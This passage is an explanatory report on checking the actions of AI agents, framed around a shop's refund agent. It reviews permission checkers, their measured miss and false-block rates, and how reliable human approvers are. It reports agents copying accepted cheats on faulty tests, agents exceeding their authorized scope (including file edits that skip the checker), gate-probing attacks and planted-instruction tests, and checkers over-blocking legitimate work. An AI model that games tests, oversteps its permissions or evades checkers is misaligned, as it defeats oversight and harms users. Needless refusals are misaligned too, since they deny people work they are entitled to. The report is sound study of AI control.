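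An alarm can show that something has changed, even if it can't restore the guarantee. Opoku and Banahene describe one that a company can check after every case without raising the overall chance of a false alarm. The shop, for example, could keep a score that starts at 1. Each wrong refund that the clerk finds multiplies the score by 6, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.975. These factors are the probabilities of each result at a 3% error rate divided by the probabilities at 0.5%. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 20, and the chance of that ever happening is at most 5% if the true error rate is 0.5% or lower. Three wrong refunds among the first 90 would set it off. The shop could start a new score after each update, but the alarm counts only the errors that the clerk notices.

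### Attackers who choose their inputs

Suppose the shop's gate meets its 1% target on ordinary traffic, but a fraudster tries different messages until one gets a low risk score. If the fraudster then sends ten copies of that message on a day when the shop also handles its usual 50 requests, at least a sixth of that day's refunds will be harmful. The target holds only for refunds that are exchangeable with past ones, and these aren't, because the fraudster chose the message based on how the gate had responded.

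Adding known attacks to the past cases helps against people who repeat those attacks. But the calibration then depends on how common they are in the sample, and a new attack may look nothing like them. The AgentDojo results have the same limitation, because the recorded attacks did not adapt to the gate. The daily limit on payouts would still hold, even against a new attack.

### Agents that copy one another

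Exchangeability can also fail without an attacker or a change in the tasks, because agents can influence one another. Only 7% of Vaid's agents cheated when they worked alone. Once a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that read it cheated. Suppose a gate accepts one in seven cheats. Accepted cheats would make up 1% of submissions in tests on single agents, which would meet a 1% target, but about 13% in such a team.

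Blocking the first cheat doesn't always stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then read the record, 59 still copied the approach, although nearly every entry showed that the reviewer had rejected it. A warning from an honest teammate worked better if it came before the cheat had been accepted.

The size of the effect varied with the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat. In the networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, the results don't show how often cheating would begin or spread among refund agents. The experiments still show that a rate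 measured on isolated agents can be far too low for the same agents in a team.

The shop could calibrate on a larger unit, as Yu and colleagues did with dependent steps. If its refund agents read one another's case notes, it could treat a whole day's work as one case. A 1% target would then need at least 99 days of records, and a 0.1% target at least 999 days, or nearly three years.

Even those records might not be enough, because replaying an episode is valid only if the gate doesn't affect the agent before it stops the run. In a team of agents, the gate's first refusal may appear in the case notes that other agents read for the rest of the day. Records from days without a gate can't show how those agents would respond, so the shop would have to collect new records with the gate running.

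## How well do automatic permission checkers work?

The statistical gates in these studies are still mostly research projects. Companies that sell coding agents use a simpler approach, in which fixed rules decide the easy cases and a model acting as permission checker approves or blocks the rest. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe one such checker in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, and do not expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees. Anthropic announced its version, auto mode, as a preview in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and it is now the default in interactive sessions.

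### How auto mode decides

When the agent proposes a tool call, the software works through these steps, according to Anthropic's documentation:

1. Rules written by the user or their company come first. A "deny" rule blocks the call, an "ask" rule sends it to the user, and an "allow" rule usually lets it run. Auto mode ignores allow rules that are broad enough to run any code.
2. Reading files and editing files in the project folder need no check, apart from edits to certain protected files. Checking every edit would slow down routine work, and the user can review edits later in the project's version history.
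3. Almost everything else goes to a fast filter, which answers yes or no without any written reasoning and leans towards blocking.
4. If the filter flags the call, the checker takes a slower second look and reasons before deciding.
5. After a block, the agent receives a reason and can try a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user decides.

The checker's own rules are written in ordinary language and are either soft or hard. A user can override a soft rule by specifically asking for the action. One soft rule covers force-pushing, which overwrites a code project's shared history. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. A hard rule applies even if the user specifically asks for the action. The built-in hard rule forbids leaking data such as code or secrets, and companies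 can add others.

Anthropic designed the checker never to approve an action that breaks a hard rule, but a model still has to recognize that the action breaks it. A deny rule in step 1 doesn't need that judgement, so the shop should put its $400 cap there. The shop could use a hard rule against sending customers' personal details to outsiders, though the checker will sometimes miss a breach. Step 1 also has gaps, because its rules match the text of a command. A rule for commands that begin with "git push" does not catch the same command written slightly differently.

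### What the checker reads

The checker reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. Anthropic withheld the agent's explanations from the checker so that the agent could not talk it into a bad decision, for instance by saying that the user had already approved. It also withheld the results of tool calls, because attackers can plant instructions in them.

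Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. The checker did worse on a set of overeager actions when the explanations and results were included. When it was given only the tool calls, it had its lowest miss rate but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

A checker that can't see results can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", which the user never named, the agent may have found the ID in query results or made it up. At the shop, such a checker would see a $90 refund for order 1182 but not the warehouse record showing that only the lamp came back.

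### The first error rates

In March, Anthropic published results for three sets of actions: real tool calls by its employees, real overeager actions, and synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removed nearly all the false blocks but more than doubled the misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified something the user said as consent. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the checker treated this as permission for a force-push.

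The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on only 52 actions, of which about nine were missed. Its 95% exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) confidence interval is roughly 8% to 30%. The same interval for the false-block rate is about 0.3% to 0.5%, which is narrower because that rate is based on 10,000 calls.

The 52 cases may also be easier than average. They came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

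### From a miss rate to harm

A miss rate is the share of dangerous proposals that a checker lets through, so to estimate how much harm gets through we also need to know how often the agent proposes something dangerous. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous and the checker misses 17% of dangerous calls, about two of them run in every 10,000 calls. If only one call in 100,000 is dangerous, the same checker lets one through in about 600,000 calls.

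The frequency of dangerous calls also affects how often a block is right. In the first case, the checker stops about eight dangerous calls and 40 harmless ones. In the second, it still stops 40 harmless calls, but usually no dangerous ones. Users who see only mistaken blocks may conclude that the checker is useless, though its error rates are the same in both cases.

The number of refusals alone does not show how well a checker works. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no review. The checker reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

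In a separate test, the checker missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. The seven denials here are consistent with that miss rate, but also with a rate of 80%. If all seven denials were right, we would expect fewer than one dangerous action among the 713 approvals at the first rate and 28 at the second.

The shop is in a better position because it has an estimate of how often its agent errs. A checker that misses 17% of wrong payouts would reduce the expected loss from $2 per refund to 34 cents, while one that misses 80% would reduce it only to $1.60. These figures exclude the cost of false blocks.

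### Changes since March

The March figures describe an older system. The checker now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default instead of Sonnet 4.6. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the checker receives information about whether any exists. It also receives information about whether a code repository is public, because an upload that is routine for a private repository could be a leak in a public one. The hard rule against leaks is also new.

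Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the checker should block pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But the checker finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, and the software may drop that message when it shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for users who need a guarantee.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the checker's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after the company strengthened it, though neither figure measures its miss rate in ordinary work. The company made auto mode the default after it stopped more dangerous commands in tests than human reviewers did.

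### Deliberately ambiguous tasks

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete branches. Some requests named the target exactly, and others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each simulated system contained both permitted targets and forbidden ones with similar names. For example, the agent was allowed to cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s, which belonged to someone else.

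The agent attempted 253 changes.

| | Out-of-scope changes let through | Acceptable changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Changes the checker reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped the checker | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

The file edits exposed a gap in the design. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects, and step 2 allowed the edit because the file was in the project folder. The shop would have the same gap if its checker checked calls to the refund tool but the agent could also add lines to a spreadsheet that the payment system processes every night.

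The skipped edits explain only part of the difference between 81% and Anthropic's 17%, because the checker also missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope changes it reviewed. Most of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Anthropic's cases were oversteps that someone had noticed in ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets as close together as they could. They stress that the two rates are not directly comparable. The shop could not use either rate as its own miss rate without knowing how many of its requests are similarly ambiguous.

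Greater caution didn't help much either. When the targets were in high-impact systems, the miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, auto mode only raised the share of tasks completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%.

### Three coding agents

The most informative study so far is *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). In November, the researchers ran the same 128 tasks on recent versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They recorded every action each agent submitted to its checker and the checker's decision.

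| Checker | Out-of-scope actions missed | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 46% | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 7% | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 20% | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The last two columns are the most worrying. A useful checker blocks out-of-scope actions much more often than authorized ones, but none of the three showed a statistically significant difference. Codex and Qwen Code blocked authorized actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones.

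The agents themselves made out-of-scope proposals for at most 3% of requests that named their target. For requests that covered a range of tickets and left out the word "my", the share was 31% for Claude Code and Qwen Code and 75% for Codex.

#### Stronger models and more information

Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the recorded actions without running them, so they could change one thing at a time. They first replaced each checker's model with a stronger one from the same company. Misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 out of 35 for Qwen Code.

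With the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from ten of 24 to one, because the model refused all 197 requests for a second look and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The researchers also had nine models judge the same 227 actions under a common procedure. The share of out-of-scope actions missed ranged from 29% to 87%. The setup that best distinguished out-of-scope actions from authorized ones missed 29% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of the authorized ones. Giving the models more information barely changed the overall miss rate, which was 58% at first, 62% when they saw the results of earlier tool calls, and 59% when they also saw the owner and status of each target. The share of authorized actions blocked fell from 25% to 16%.

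#### Rules that nobody had stated

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this limit. Even if the tool results showed that a file belonged to a colleague, a checker would have had no basis for blocking the deletion.

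Ji and colleagues say their answer key mechanically applies the limits in each request. Yang and colleagues' finding casts doubt on that, and missing rules probably also account for much of the 81%.

Yang and colleagues next added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and part of the system the agent could touch, without listing the permitted targets. The checkers then judged the same recorded actions again.

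| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell for all three checkers, although the drop in Codex's false blocks could be due to chance. A stricter threshold would normally reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

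The agents themselves also behaved better when the rules were stated. When they repeated all 128 tasks, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code still left many tasks unfinished for other reasons.

These results are a best case, because the added sentences came from the answer key and so were complete and correct. A manager's instructions will often be incomplete or wrong. Yang and colleagues did not test partial or mistaken rules, or attackers who adapt to the checker.

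#### The errors that remained

Some of the remaining misses occurred because the checker lacked facts. A command to cancel a job contains only the job's number, so a checker that knows the ownership rule can't apply it unless it also knows who owns the job. In the common procedure, stating the rules left the miss rate on job cancellations at 60%. Adding the tool results reduced it to 4%.

This problem comes from hiding tool results from the checker, as Claude Code and Qwen Code do. Claude Code has a partial solution: a company's own code can attach a note to a tool result, and the checker reads the note without reading the result. The shop's code could look up the warehouse record and add "only the lamp came back", which would give the checker the relevant fact without exposing it to text from a customer.

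Codex's checker made a different mistake. It rates how well the user's request authorizes an action and how risky the action is. In the second of two runs with the rules stated, it rated authorization as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium risk, mostly on the grounds that the action was small or reversible. A fixed rule that blocked every action with a low authorization rating would have stopped those 16, though it might also have blocked some acceptable actions.

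### Missing authorization that looks like random error

Suppose the manager tells the refund agent only to "handle returns", and the checker approves a $90 refund that includes the unreturned kettle. A clerk who reviews the case marks the approval as a miss, using a rule that the checker never received. The shop needs to add a sentence stating that rule to the instructions. Buying a stronger model or lowering the confidence threshold would not supply the missing rule.

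When no rule settles whether an action is allowed, a checker's verdicts can easily look random. Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's default checker judge the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A small difference in how the model weighs the request may be enough to change the answer. Even with clear rules, Codex missed 17 of 84 actions in one run and 22 in the next.

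Anthropic instructs its checker, roughly, to block whatever the request does not clearly cover. Under the original requests, it had the lowest miss rate of the three checkers but also the highest false-block rate. This would be expected if the requests were just as vague about the authorized actions, since the checker would then block many of those too.

A better model can't help a permission checker when two cases differ only in information the checker doesn't see. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) contains 142 tasks, each with one version where an action is authorized and another where it isn't. In 140 of them, the two versions have identical text, so a checker that reads only the text can do no better than guess, and guessing gets both versions right at most a quarter of the time.

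A checker can also have a rule that is too vague. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) gave 23 models one-sentence definitions of hazards, such as permanently deleting data, and then added examples of what each rule did and did not cover. With the examples, the share of hazards that the models caught rose by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and false alarms fell for 21 of the 23. Jev 1.14 interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions before the examples were added and 4.8% afterward, while its misses fell from 10.7% to 1.8%. The test cases were synthetic, and Beno's company is developing a product of this kind, but the pattern matches what Yang and colleagues found.

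Models still make many mistakes when they are told explicitly who can authorize what. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as agents, without a separate checker, on 135 pairs of scenarios to see whether they would act on authorized requests and refuse unauthorized ones. With no information about who could authorize what, the models got both halves right in 5.8% of pairs. With a label on the source of each tool result and a list of what the user was allowed to do, they got both right in 49%, but still failed on 37% of the authorized requests.

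The shop can use the same method to sort its own checker's mistakes by cause. When the clerk finds a mistake, the shop can add the rule the clerk applied to the checker's instructions and run the same decision ten times. If the checker is now right every time, the rule was probably missing. If it is still wrong every time, the checker may lack a fact, such as the warehouse record. A mixture of right and wrong answers points to random error, and only those cases call for a better model, a threshold or a second review.

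## How reliable is human approval?

The case for sending doubtful refunds to a person depends heavily on the escalation rule's assumption that the clerk misses one wrong refund in five. A human reviewer, like a permission checker, has a miss rate and a false-block rate. Experimenters can measure both by choosing requests they know to be good or bad and showing them to people.

### One dangerous command

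In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, its permission checker, on the same commands.

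| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so having them review what auto mode allowed would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers and auto mode had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

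Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain only part of that drop. Testers who click without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late commands may have gone to less careful people.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. The study also used only one kind of prompt, a plainly dangerous command, which suits an automatic checker better than the ambiguous requests in Yang and colleagues' tests. Anthropic does not report how often the testers blocked harmless commands.

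### Approval in real sessions

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, which may be reasonable if nearly all the requests are safe. They reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they evidently don't approve everything. But users can reject a plan just because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper on agents that mishandle files, found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of these, the user had approved everything in advance. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

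Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. For each session, a model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

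Users choose their own mode, which could explain some of the gap. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each call by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions involve more chances to damage a live system, however well users review the calls.

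The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then appear in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, reversing the order seen among flagged sessions. The figures show that serious harm gets past manual approval, but not how much of it auto mode would have prevented.

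### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve, is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which few people read or understood the permission screens that appeared when they installed an app. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 agent users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

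In other experiments, reviewers did better than Anthropic's testers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond the task. People who reviewed each action blocked 59.6% of these seven and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. Some of the seven were arguably harmless, such as a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people allowed. Excluding that call, they blocked 68% of the actions that went beyond the task.

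Yan's participants read plain descriptions and made only 18 decisions, and more than a third of the requests were bad. Anthropic's testers saw one bad request in a session. In this respect, the refund clerk's work is more like that of Anthropic's testers, since an error rate of 0.5% means only one payout in 200 is wrong.

People can also be confident in a poor review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 programmers supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The shop therefore can't find its clerk's weak reviews by asking how sure the clerk was. Time spent was a better guide, because programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

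A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. The bias isn't universal. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both cadets at the US military academy and members of the public rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A shop clerk who did this would instead keep customers waiting for refunds they were owed.

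### What a careless review is worth

The table applies the escalation rule, pL(1 − m) > h, to a $400 refund that costs $2 to review, using different values of m, the reviewer's miss rate.

| Reviewer | Bad requests stopped | Chance of error above which a review pays |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk assumed earlier | 80% | 0.625% |
| Yan's participants, approving every action | 59.6% | 0.84% |
| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 13.6% | 3.7% |
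| The same testers, after 50 prompts | about 5% | about 10% |

None of these people were checking refunds, so the shop would have to measure its own clerk. Still, the range in their results can affect whether a review is worth its cost. If only errors in the payout call lose money, the chance of error is 0.5%, and a $2 review at the testers' overall rate saves 27 cents. If an error at any of the 20 steps can cause a wrong payout, the same review saves about $5.20. At the testers' rate after 50 prompts, it saves only $1.90, slightly less than it costs.

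A careless review takes seconds and may cost much less than $2, but it lets through about six in seven wrong refunds. The shop therefore shouldn't raise its caps just because a person has clicked "approve".

### Fewer requests

If reviewers tire, the shop may catch more mistakes by asking a clerk to check fewer refunds. Suppose the ten riskiest of the day's 50 refunds contain 60% of the wrong ones. A clerk who checks those ten and catches 80% of the errors among them stops 48% of all wrong refunds, far more than a clerk who checks all 50 but catches only 13.6%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a tiring reviewer and similarly finds that escalating more actions can make the system less safe. That result comes from a model, not a study of people.

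Yan's experiment is less encouraging. In one group, an automatic checker handled eight of the 18 actions and left the other ten for people to approve or block. Those ten included all seven that went beyond the task, and people blocked only 53.9% of these, even though the checker had removed most of the harmless requests.

Another group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of overreaching actions blocked fell by about 20 percentage points, even counting those blocked by "never" rules. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every action individually. Selection explains some of the difference in approval rates, since the people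 most opposed to an action could rule it out with "never", but it can't explain the drop in total blocking. Yan assigned some later recruits directly to the standing-rules group, so the comparison was not fully random.

A system can also send fewer approval requests by learning from past approvals. But Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. If the clerk has approved 50 goodwill payments in a row, the shop should check some of them before it lets the agent make such payments without approval.

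### Review of plans

A person could review the agent's plan once instead of approving every step. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with them, but they may still misjudge them. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people worked with plans from an older model. At most 27% of any group judged correctly whether to trust the plan on the three tasks with flawed plans, compared with at least 75% on the three with good plans. People who could edit the plans improved one of the flawed ones, but on average they made the good ones worse.

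Checks partway through a task can also save work, because people find a mistake before the agent builds on it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) placed checks where their model predicted the least time lost to errors and interruptions. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred this to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. For the shop, a useful moment would be after the agent has worked out which items came back and before it pays, because a plan to "refund the returned items" can't show that the agent will later count the kettle among them.

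### What the reviewer sees

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which would have broken the user's instructions. In one example, the user had allowed an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent asked to send the auditor a file, and the request looked fine unless the reviewer knew that the file contained raw invoice data.

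| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last step only reorganised the facts, and the estimate was too imprecise to tell whether it affected unsafe approvals. At the shop, the clerk needs the warehouse record as well as the exact amount and order number.

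The reviewers with the most helpful screen also refused 14.2% of the good requests. If a clerk performed as they did when checking 1,000 refunds, five of them wrong, the clerk would stop about four wrong ones and hold up 141 good ones. A clerk who seldom saw a bad refund would probably be less suspicious and refuse fewer refunds of both kinds.

A clearer display can also make people too sure of themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave 12 people a redesigned view of an agent's work. The participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

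### One approval for one action

An approval gives little protection if the agent can use it for a different action. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) take European payment rules as a model. When a customer approves an online payment, the authentication code is valid only for the amount and payee on the screen, and changing either one cancels it. Approval of an agent's action should likewise cover one exact tool call, work once and expire. The system should also generate the text shown to the approver from the call itself, because an agent could describe its request misleadingly.

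Kodathala and colleagues audited ten programs for running agents and could check this link between approval and action in eight. In four of those eight, the action could still change after approval. Fixing this guarantees that the refund the clerk approved is the one that runs. It does not improve the clerk's judgement, and the researchers did not test human reviewers.

Silence should never count as approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms share a pattern in which the agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. If a shop's refunds instead go through whenever nobody answers within an hour, every mistaken refund that times out while the clerk is at lunch will be paid. Waiting for an explicit decision causes delay, so the shop needs a second reviewer or a deadline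 after which the request expires.

### Planted mistakes

The shop can measure its clerk's miss rate much as Anthropic measured its testers', by mixing known bad refunds into the queue and making sure none can be paid. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting errors this way and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. If the clerk catches 24 of 30, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. The planted refunds have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, or the result won't show how well the clerk catches those mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues also caution that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

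Planted errors may keep people alert only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after one where the agent had visibly failed. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Both samples are small.

### A specialist with a few grave decisions

How a developer clicks through dozens of prompts is a poor guide to how well a specialist reviews two serious decisions a day. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and when it first described auto mode, it wrote that the checker was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of such changes. The 13.6% figure is not evidence against that advice, because the study didn't test careful review of a few important changes.

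Expertise seems to help. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the advanced group had only seven people. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave their own estimate before they saw the AI's advice. They then dropped a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the rate after wrong advice must have been higher. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

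Experts still miss errors, so the shop should test them too. But it can give them more time when more money is at stake. A $4,000 refund with a 0.5% chance of error has an expected loss of $20. A careless $2 review that stops 13.6% of errors saves $2.72, for a net gain of 72 cents. A review that takes five times as long, costs $10 and stops 80% of errors saves $16, for a net gain of $6. On a $60 refund with the same chance of error, the expected loss is 30 cents, so neither review is worth paying for.

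## Which decisions still need a person?

The shop can judge whether a review is worthwhile only if it has reasonable figures for the chance of error, the loss and the reviewer's miss rate. For some actions it can't get those figures, and for others no figure would settle whether a review is needed. There are five possible reasons: the possible loss is too large to test for, only the user knows what they want, harmful and harmless cases look alike, an opponent adapts, or someone has to be accountable for the decision.

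None of these is enough on its own to justify a human checkpoint, where an action waits until a person approves or refuses it. The checkpoint mostly adds delay unless the person also has information or decision-making authority that the software lacks.

### Losses too large to test for

The refund agent would need more than 300 years of error-free requests to show that the shop could trust it with a tool for deleting its $4 million order database. The shop could instead give it the tool and have the clerk approve each deletion. Suppose the agent wrongly proposes a deletion once in 10,000 requests and the clerk misses one in five. A wrong deletion then goes through once in 50,000 requests, for an expected loss of $80 per request. Adding a second clerk who judges independently and has the same miss rate would reduce this to $16, still eight times the $2 the shop was willing to accept.

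When the possible loss is very large, it is therefore better to withhold the tool than to ask for approval. Anthropic's hard rules against leaking data work in a similar way. A user who wants to send secrets outside has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. If the shop's staff ever need to delete the database, for instance when they replace the system, they would start the deletion themselves. That is safer than judging a request in a queue, because they already know the reason for the deletion.

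### Wishes that nobody has stated

In Yang and colleagues' tests, most out-of-scope actions broke rules that nobody had stated. A person can supply a missing rule, but the right person to ask depends on the decision. Suppose a customer writes that a $45 kettle has stopped working and asks the shop to "sort it out". The customer knows whether they want a refund or a new kettle, while the clerk would have to guess, just as the agent would. With a goodwill payment, the customer would obviously want the money, and the manager has to decide whether the shop should pay.

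Some decisions need a person only once. If the manager says that a refund covers only the returned items, the shop can add this to the policy. Goodwill payments are harder to turn into a rule, because the manager may consider the customer's history, the tone of the complaint and how the shop is doing that month.

Anthropic describes two internal incidents that show when a decision needs a person. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The permission checker blocked this and asked the user what to do next. Asking made sense because the user might know of another private place for the report. In the other, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The user had already specified read-only access, so asking again would only have added delay.

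### Cases that look alike

A gate can't separate harmful refunds from harmless ones that get the same scores, and neither can a clerk who sees only the same information. If the missing fact is in a record the shop already holds, such as a replacement order, connecting that record to the gate helps with every later refund without taking any clerk time.

A person is more useful when no system holds the missing fact. Suppose a customer says a $400 parcel never arrived, but the courier's record shows a delivery. The clerk can phone the courier and ask where the driver left it. If one such claim in five is false, a call that always reveals the truth saves $80 on average and costs $10 in staff time. However, this kind of investigation takes the clerk longer than an ordinary approval.

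### Opponents who adapt

A fraudster can use trial and error on a clerk as well as on a gate. If the clerk catches 80% of false claims and judges each one independently, a fraudster who sends five versions has a 67% chance of getting at least one through. With 20 versions, the chance is 99%. The fraudster could also send a run of harmless requests first to tire the clerk.

Automatic checkers don't get tired, but they are rarely tested against an attacker who adapts. At Anthropic's request, the evaluation company Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's checker. By the rule of three, zero successes across 72 scenarios put the upper limit on the attack success rate against Claude at about 4%. The limit would be about 0.4% if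 all 720 attempts were independent, but repeated runs of the same scenario are not.

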